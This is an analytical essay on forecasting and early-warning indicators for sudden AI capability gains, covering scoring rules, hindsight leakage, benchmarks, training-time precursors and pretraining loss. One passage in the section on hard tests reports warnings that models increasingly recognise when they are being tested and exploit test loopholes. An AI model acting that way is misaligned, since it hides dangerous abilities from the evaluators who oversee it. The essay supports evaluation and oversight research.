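Rémi Coulom's estimate that month was "maybe ten years", with no probability attached. A forecaster who read this as a 50% chance by May 2024, with the same chance in every month, would have given a 17% chance by the end of 2016. That forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.689 and a skill of 1 − 0.689/0.476 = −0.45. A forecaster who gave a 50% chance by the end of 2016 would have had a skill of 0.47.

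The answer depends heavily on the reference:

| Reference | Its forecast | Its Brier score | Skill of the 17% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance of a win | 1% | 0.980 | 0.30 |
| Go trend, standard deviation of one year | 16% | 0.706 | 0.02 |
| Go trend, standard deviation of two years | 31% | 0.476 | −0.45 |

Compared with someone who thought a win almost impossible, the 17% forecast looks perceptive. Compared with the public trend, it is average or poor.

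The formula can reward dishonest forecasts, especially of rare events, if organisers calculate skill separately for each question and average the results. Suppose the reference is 10% and a forecaster believes the chance is 30%. If the event doesn't happen, the reference score is only 0.01, so dividing by it turns even a modest error into a very poor skill score. The forecaster would get the best expected skill by saying 0.5%, far below the reference, despite believing the chance is well above it. Organisers should therefore add up the forecaster's scores and the reference scores over many questions before dividing. Alternatively, they could subtract the forecaster's score from the reference score instead of dividing, which keeps the rule strictly proper even for a single question.

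### Who builds the reference, and when

The Go example shows why forecasters might not accept the result. Public information in 2014 didn't settle whether the standard deviation should be one year or two, yet that choice determined whether the 17% forecast was about as good as the reference or much worse. Someone who picked the rule in 2016 could have justified either verdict. The rule also left out relevant evidence, such as the unchanged four-stone handicap.

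Hindsight makes this worse, because the person building the reference usually knows what happened. The average shift in Fischhoff's experiments was about 11 points. A shift of that size would have raised the Go reference from 31% to 42% and lowered the skill of the 17% forecast from −0.45 to −1.05.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, analyse the same problem in language models, which researchers often test by asking them to "predict" past events. They assume that leaked knowledge moves a forecast some fraction of the way towards the true outcome. Moving it halfway produces 75% of the largest possible improvement in its Brier score. For an event that happened, a forecast that would have been 10% without leakage would become 55%, and its score would improve from 0.81 to about 0.20. The improvement is largest where the forecast without leakage would have been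 furthest from the outcome, so leakage distorts scores most on the questions that record a jump.

A language model supposedly trained before the event can't be relied on as an unbiased reference, because Paleka and colleagues found that the dates developers give for the end of a model's training data are unreliable. They also found that search engines can't dependably exclude later pages. When they searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results featured the virology institute that became famous only during the pandemic. A search for AI papers from 2011 could likewise put the precursors of AlexNet at the top because people now know they mattered.

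Testing whether a model has such knowledge is also hard. A common check is whether the model does better on events from before its training data ends than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie ran a similar comparison on five leading models, but used only events from after the training data ended, which the models could not have memorised. Four of the five models still seemed to have hindsight, apparently because models know more about periods close to the end of their training.

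The best solution is to settle everything before the outcomes are known. The contest's organisers would publish the questions, save dated copies of the papers and test results that count as evidence, and state the exact rule for turning that evidence into a probability, including the standard deviation. Forecasters could object to the rule before they entered. The organisers would also need to specify how they will measure the result, because the measurement can change. Most of the tasks in OSWorld changed during 2025, and the starting score for FrontierMath came from OpenAI, while the final one came from Epoch AI, whose scores are often lower.

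The evidence used for scoring needs exact dates. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, registered her forecasts on December 13, 2024. According to her review of those forecasts, OpenAI announced its o3 model about a week later, raising the best FrontierMath score from about 2% to 24%. Before the announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30% below the eventual score, and afterwards it was about 10% above it, according to Epoch AI. Judging forecasts made before and after the announcement against the same reference would count the later forecasters' extra information as skill.

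A frozen reference can also become outdated. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes this complaint about recent comparisons between AI systems and superforecasters, in which the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts date from July 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the complaint is fair. Organisers can avoid the problem by keeping the rule fixed and updating the evidence, for instance by adding new public results on the first day of each quarter and recalculating the reference.

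A rule written in advance will miss precursors that nobody thought to include. For example, a rule for Go based on handicap stones would not have counted the neural-network papers of December 2014. This is acceptable in a scoring system, because a forecaster who noticed those papers and raised the chance of an early win would have deserved credit for using evidence the rule left out.

### First demonstration, reliable performance and wide adoption

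Many forecasting questions combine several events that can happen years apart. The Millennium Prize forecasts, for example, depended on both AI's ability to find a proof and how quickly mathematicians would accept one. It would be better to ask and score separate questions about when any system first does the task, when a system does it reliably, and when many people use it.

Imagine two forecasters answering three questions about driverless cars in the spring of 2004.

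| Question | What happened | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will one finish the desert course by the end of 2005? | Yes | 90% | 30% |
| Will one carry paying passengers reliably by 2015? | No | 50% | 10% |
| Will there be ten million by 2020? | No | 50% | 10% |
| Average Brier score | | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Forecasters A and B have identical averages, but A would have been the better person to ask about the next prototype, and B about whether to invest in a taxi company.

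The same thing happened with real forecasts for 2025. Cotra overestimated progress on nearly every test, but she expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach only about $17 billion, and it reached about $30.5 billion. The survey's respondents forecast most tests well, but their median forecast for revenue was also too low, at $16 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the right one, the growth rates many people assumed would have given at most $19 billion. The respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. An average over all these questions would have hidden how much worse people were at forecasting revenue and public opinion than test scores.

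Forecasters should be asked about reliability separately, because a model can first succeed at a task long before it does so reliably. The research group METR estimates the length of the software tasks that an AI model can complete at a given success rate, measuring length by the time a human expert needs. In late 2025, according to Cotra, the best model could complete tasks of almost five hours with a 50% success rate. In April 2026, the longest tasks that any model could complete 80% of the time still took an expert only about an hour and a half.

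That month, the Forecasting Research Institute began asking its panel how long those 80% tasks would be by the end of 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The panel had expected the length to roughly double by December, and most of that increase came within three weeks. Anthropic had announced the model before the survey opened, so a reference forecast could have included the announcement as a precursor, but not METR's measurement.

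## What an early-warning indicator can and cannot do

Forecasts like the panel's can go out of date within weeks, so anyone who has to prepare for a jump would like something faster. An early-warning indicator is a rule for raising an alarm after a particular observation, such as a test score above a stated level.

### One alarm in three

Someone has to set the indicator's trigger in advance, because in hindsight it is easy to pick one that would have worked. Users also need to know how often the indicator raises false alarms. If 1,000 precursors appear and 100 of them lead to a jump, an indicator that catches 90% of those raises 90 correct alarms. If it also fires on 20% of the other 900, it raises 180 false alarms, so only one in three of its alarms is correct.

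| Indicator | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, fires on 20% of the rest | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| Catches 100%, fires on 20% of the rest | 100 | 180 | 36% |
| Catches 90%, fires on 5% of the rest | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Two independent indicators like the one in the top row, both of which must fire | 81 | 36 | 69% |
| As in the top row, but only 1% of precursors lead to a jump | 9 | 198 | 4% |

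Catching every jump would barely raise the share of alarms that are right, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 5% would double it. Requiring two indicators to agree works about as well, but only if their errors are independent, which is often not true of two tests of the same model. The 10% is also an assumption, because nobody has measured the real share for AI. Doing so would require listing every demonstration that once looked promising.

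An alarm that is right one time in three can still be worth acting on. If each response costs $1 million and a response to a real jump prevents $10 million of damage, responding to three alarms costs $3 million and prevents $10 million on average. The absence of an alarm is also useful. In the first example, the indicator gives no alarm for 730 precursors, and only 10 of these lead to a jump, so the chance of a jump is 1.4% when there is no alarm, compared with 10% for all precursors.

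An early-warning indicator has to give more lead time than the response takes, and the wait until the next test uses up part of that time. In its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind tries to allow for this wait by planning "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold. The threshold is meant to show when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests.

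Such a threshold may have to be far below the dangerous level. Suppose a skill doubles every five months, roughly the rate the UK's AI Security Institute estimated for hacking in early 2026, and the company tests its models every five months. An alert at half the dangerous level is then just early enough. But if the next model might be seven months ahead of the trend, as Mythos was on Epoch AI's index, the alert has to allow for 12 months of progress, and the threshold falls to 19% of the dangerous level. Allowing another five months for a response lowers it to about 9%. Many models well short of the dangerous level would cross a threshold that low, so earlier warning means more false alarms.

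### Contests with hidden answers

The best public indicator so far is probably CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape, and finding that shape in the laboratory can take years. Every two years since 1994, CASP's organisers have collected proteins whose shapes laboratories have found or are about to find, but have not published. Teams predict each shape from the protein's amino acid sequence, and independent assessors score the predictions from 0 to 100. The score is roughly the percentage of the chain that a team placed close to the right position, and researchers informally treat about 90 as comparable to a laboratory result.

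In 2018, DeepMind entered AlphaFold in CASP, a protein structure prediction contest, for the first time and came first. On the hardest proteins, which have no known relative to use as a template, it made the best prediction for 25 out of 43, compared with 3 for the next team. Two years later, a redesigned AlphaFold reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100 across all the proteins.

The 2018 result was thus a clear public precursor, two years ahead, and it gave some idea of the size of the 2020 advance. On the hardest proteins, the best median score was around 40 in 2016, and AlphaFold raised it to just under 60 in 2018. Another gain of the same size would have brought it to nearly 80 in 2020, and the actual score was 87. A biologist who made that calculation would have expected very useful predictions, but probably not ones that rivalled laboratory results.

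CASP works well because nobody can train on unpublished answers, and because the organisers have asked much the same question for decades. But a good contest result shows only that the method works in the contest. DARPA's desert race was also well run and public, but driverless taxis took almost 20 years to become common in even a few cities. A contest every two years would be too slow for recent mathematics, where ten months separated the first Erdős problems from the Riemann hypothesis.

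### First scores on hard tests

Tests on which every model scores close to zero seem like a natural early-warning system, and the first score above 10% could serve as the trigger. OpenAI's o3 crossed that threshold on FrontierMath in December 2024, more than 20 months before the Navier–Stokes proof. It solved about a quarter of the problems, when the best earlier score was about 2%.

There were decent reasons to distrust the warning at the time. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that OpenAI had paid for the test's development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day of the o3 announcement. Test problems also leak into training data. On the MMLU exam, GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option 57% of the time, which suggests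 it may have seen some of the questions before.

On MATH, the same trigger would have given no warning, because the best published score went straight from 6.9% to 50.3%. Only someone who ran the test on a public model would have had warning. An organisation that wants this kind of indicator has to test every major model itself, as soon as it gets access.

The choice of scale also matters. METR's measure of the length of task that a model can complete seems useful as a trigger because it is easy to picture, but some tenfold increases in it are much easier to achieve than others. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than those taking two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes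 to 5 hours. A rule that fired on any tenfold increase would have fired too readily in the early years.

Hard tests can miss jumps too. Epoch AI suggests that one of its four measures may have shown no acceleration because companies had not focused their recent training on that kind of task. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities useful for AI research were becoming harder to measure.

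### Products with a few customers

Unlike tests, niche products can show that somebody values a capability outside the laboratory, but only if the rule for raising an alarm counts the right thing. A rule that counted contracts would have raised a false alarm for Watson, which had agreements with more than 50 hospitals. Counting customers who could check each result themselves would have avoided that error and raised an alarm for XBOW nine months before Mythos.

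Products will give little warning of a capability that has no legal customers. Hardly anyone openly sells finished attacks or help with biological weapons, so this indicator may never detect the abilities that governments worry about most.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Tests, contests and products show what a system can do only after it is finished. Measurements during training could give an earlier warning, but only if something measurable changes before the ability appears. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether it does.

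*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On one set of arithmetic problems, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and accuracy rose sharply only at 13 billion parameters. If many abilities behave like this, a laboratory could watch its models improve steadily and still not know what the next one will be able to do.

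Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that sudden jumps in scores usually come from how researchers mark the answers. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under two measures, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic answers with some correct digits, scores rose smoothly with model size. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough measure.

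All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the sudden jumps on graphs. This helps anyone designing an indicator, because partial credit may rise before the score that matters does. But the designer has to find the smooth measure beforehand and work out what level of it corresponds to a useful skill, since a model that gets most digits right is still no use for accounting. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues treated the dispute over whether abilities appear smoothly or suddenly as unsettled, and more examples of smooth and broken curves are unlikely to end it. A better test is to predict when abilities will appear and count how often the predictions are wrong.

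### Forecasting an ability during training

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, ran such a test on very small language models, using a single consumer graphics card. The ability was induction, which means recognizing a repeated sequence and continuing it the same way. For example, a model that has read "A B" should predict "B" when "A" appears again. Models tend to learn this abruptly. Earlier research had found that a simpler component, the previous-token head, forms first and lets the model use information from the previous word.

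Howe trained 30 two-layer models with the same settings and different random starting points. They learned induction after between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps. The previous-token head crossed a set threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of the run. The models formed this head in nearly the same order as they learned induction (a rank correlation of 0.977).

Training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, ranked the models equally well. But its median lead was 50 steps, and in at least one model it crossed the threshold only after induction had appeared. The two indicators would have looked equally good if judged by correlation alone.

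To count false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not learn induction, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. For the blind tests, the rule was public and fixed before the new models existed.

| Blind test | What changed | Models that learned induction within the predicted range | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A wider model and less repetition in the text | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
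| Second | A different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Third, with a revised rule | A new learning rate (how much each step changes the model) | 5 of 5 | None |

Howe then tried to find a case where the rule failed by inventing a language in which looking back one word was useful even without induction. The previous-token head formed in models that could never learn induction, and the indicator raised a false alarm in all ten of them. Requiring the model's actual copying to improve slightly at the same moment removed all ten false alarms and gave a median lead of 1,900 steps.

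The indicator raised no false alarms in 33 blocked runs when the combined rule was applied where needed. But an indicator with an actual false-alarm rate of nearly 9% would have a 5% chance of raising none in 33 runs. At 9%, and with the other assumptions of the first example, only about half of its alarms would be right, which is still much better than one in three.

The rule needed revising because the 975-step lead depended on the speed of training. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the lead, but the alarm still came about 84% of the way to the event in runs of very different lengths. If the same proportion held for a leading model whose training lasted 100 days, the laboratory would get about 16 days' notice of an ability that appeared on the last day.

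There is no good reason yet to think Howe's result would hold for leading models. Howe studied one simple ability whose precursor researchers already knew, and nobody knows the equivalent precursor for building exploits or proving theorems. Laboratories also train each leading model only once, so they have no similar runs to calibrate on and no versions in which they deliberately blocked the ability. The precursor did form first in seven sets of public models from outside laboratories, but those models have at most about a billion parameters. Howe is the sole author and kept the record of advance predictions himself.

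Some of the failures in the paper may be more useful to a large laboratory than the successes. In 466 earlier runs on other tasks, one signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it failed when Howe tested it on new runs. It had mostly been detecting a change in how he trained the models. The indicators with the fewest false alarms also lost the most warning time when the training method changed, and AI companies change their methods often.

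### The fall in pretraining loss

Laboratories can already measure pretraining loss on their largest models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and the loss is lower when it gives the actual next token a higher probability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published this loss for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code.

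Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the 13 models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Nine months of progress at the new rate equals more than five years at the old one. By AI Impacts' method, that would put OpenAI between four and five years ahead of its earlier trend, which is a very large change but short of the ten years needed for a discontinuity.

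The exact size is uncertain. METR gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the sample of code is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens along the way. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

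A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), argues for a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then made up the lost ground all at once. Spread evenly over the whole period, the same total fall in loss would be about 0.045 a year, with no break. Anthropic's loss gives this explanation some support. Techkoll reports that it kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat, and that its recent acceleration is less clear. But Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, so a recovery at OpenAI is probably not the full explanation.

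Pretraining loss has so far been a poor indicator of capability jumps. It did not reflect the arrival of reasoning models at all. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Most of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, and the loss does not reflect it. In 2026, by contrast, the loss fell much faster, but neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR showed a matching change in trend. METR's staff suggest, only as a possibility, that models also differ in how well they use long answers, which could raise scores while the loss stays flat.

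Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gives the next token would rise from 49.7% to 50.7% across that range. Crossing it would take 11 months at the old rate and less than seven weeks at the new rate.

If a warning doesn't specify an event, it can't be proved false, so nobody can calculate its false-alarm rate. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. This is Yudkowsky's old objection to smooth curves, and it seems right here. Pretraining loss can show that a laboratory has changed how it trains its models, but so far it can't show what those models will be able to do.

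### What laboratories could disclose

Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they will not cross until they can monitor their models better. They would first need figures they can compare. Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 91, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 170. Their losses per token would be 0.70 and 0.54. Measuring loss per character would remove this problem, but the companies would still have to test on the same text.

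Twelve days after OpenAI published its curve, Anthropic published its own. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the exchange but had reservations about limits based on loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he agrees that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. However, according to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's position, a limit on loss would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. Loss would then gradually stop working as an early-warning indicator.

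Publishing individual results sooner would now add little warning, since companies held back the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs for only a few days. Publishing regular measurements could add more. OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in about February 2026, roughly half a year before the Navier–Stokes proof, but outsiders did not see the figures until November, two days after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

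The most useful thing companies could publish is probably the number of internal results that looked like the start of a jump but weren't followed by one. Companies know this number, and without it outsiders can't estimate how often a private precursor leads to a jump. Companies usually announce their successes, so the public sees a biased sample, as in the studies that covered only successful household appliances.

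Pachocki admits that publishing the loss figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Sarma and colleagues say companies may also worry about regulators and their reputations, so each has a reason to wait for the others. They suggest a shared format for measuring how far AI is automating AI research, with the results exchanged through voluntary commitments or a government arrangement. They think outsiders' guesses from indirect signs would be far less reliable.

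### Automatic trip wires

Sarma and colleagues also set out a framework of indicators for government officials and other decision-makers. Language models drafted most of the text, and RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised it.

| Area | What to watch | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | Scores on tests that resist memorisation | Whether current methods are enough |
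| Automation of AI research | The share of research and engineering that AI does | Whether AI will speed up its own development |
| Economic value | Productivity, and use beyond trial projects | How far use lags behind capability |
| Computing power | The cost of training, and whether more of it still helps | Whether returns are diminishing |
| Sensitive abilities | Tests of hacking, biology and independent operation | Whether knowledge has become practical ability |

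One argument against having early-warning indicators trigger a response automatically is that thresholds are hard to choose in advance, people dispute their importance when a model crosses one, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. AI systems passed professional exams and made obsolete tests that were meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

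Their own framework shows how quickly such judgements go out of date. It describes leading models as well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar puzzles, although another chapter gives a score of roughly 85% for Google's best model. It also describes models as limited in their ability to carry out complex operations in sensitive areas by themselves. Both descriptions date from early 2026, and Anthropic announced Mythos in April. A government that had tied a law to either one would soon have had to rewrite the law.

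*AI Security Priorities* (2026) takes the other side, at least for hacking. It proposes research to help governments define "red lines" or policy triggers at specific capability thresholds, so that they can respond to evidence and not just react to events. It accepts that nobody can predict the effects on society perfectly. The history that Sarma and colleagues cite could also support this view. If officials let one milestone after another pass without doing much, perhaps the milestones didn't matter, or perhaps officials can always find a reason to wait unless they have committed beforehand to act.

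An alarm that is right one time in three is too unreliable to justify halting a training run automatically, but reliable enough to justify repeating a test, briefing a minister or starting to fix software. Governments could therefore set the trigger and a deadline for reviewing each alarm, and leave the decision about halting training to the review. Sarma and colleagues propose something similar, with explicit triggers for reassessing plans. One of their examples is an AI system that completes software projects that take several weeks on its own, which outsiders can test for once they have access to the system. Another is AI automating more than half of AI research, which outsiders could judge only from what the laboratories tell them.
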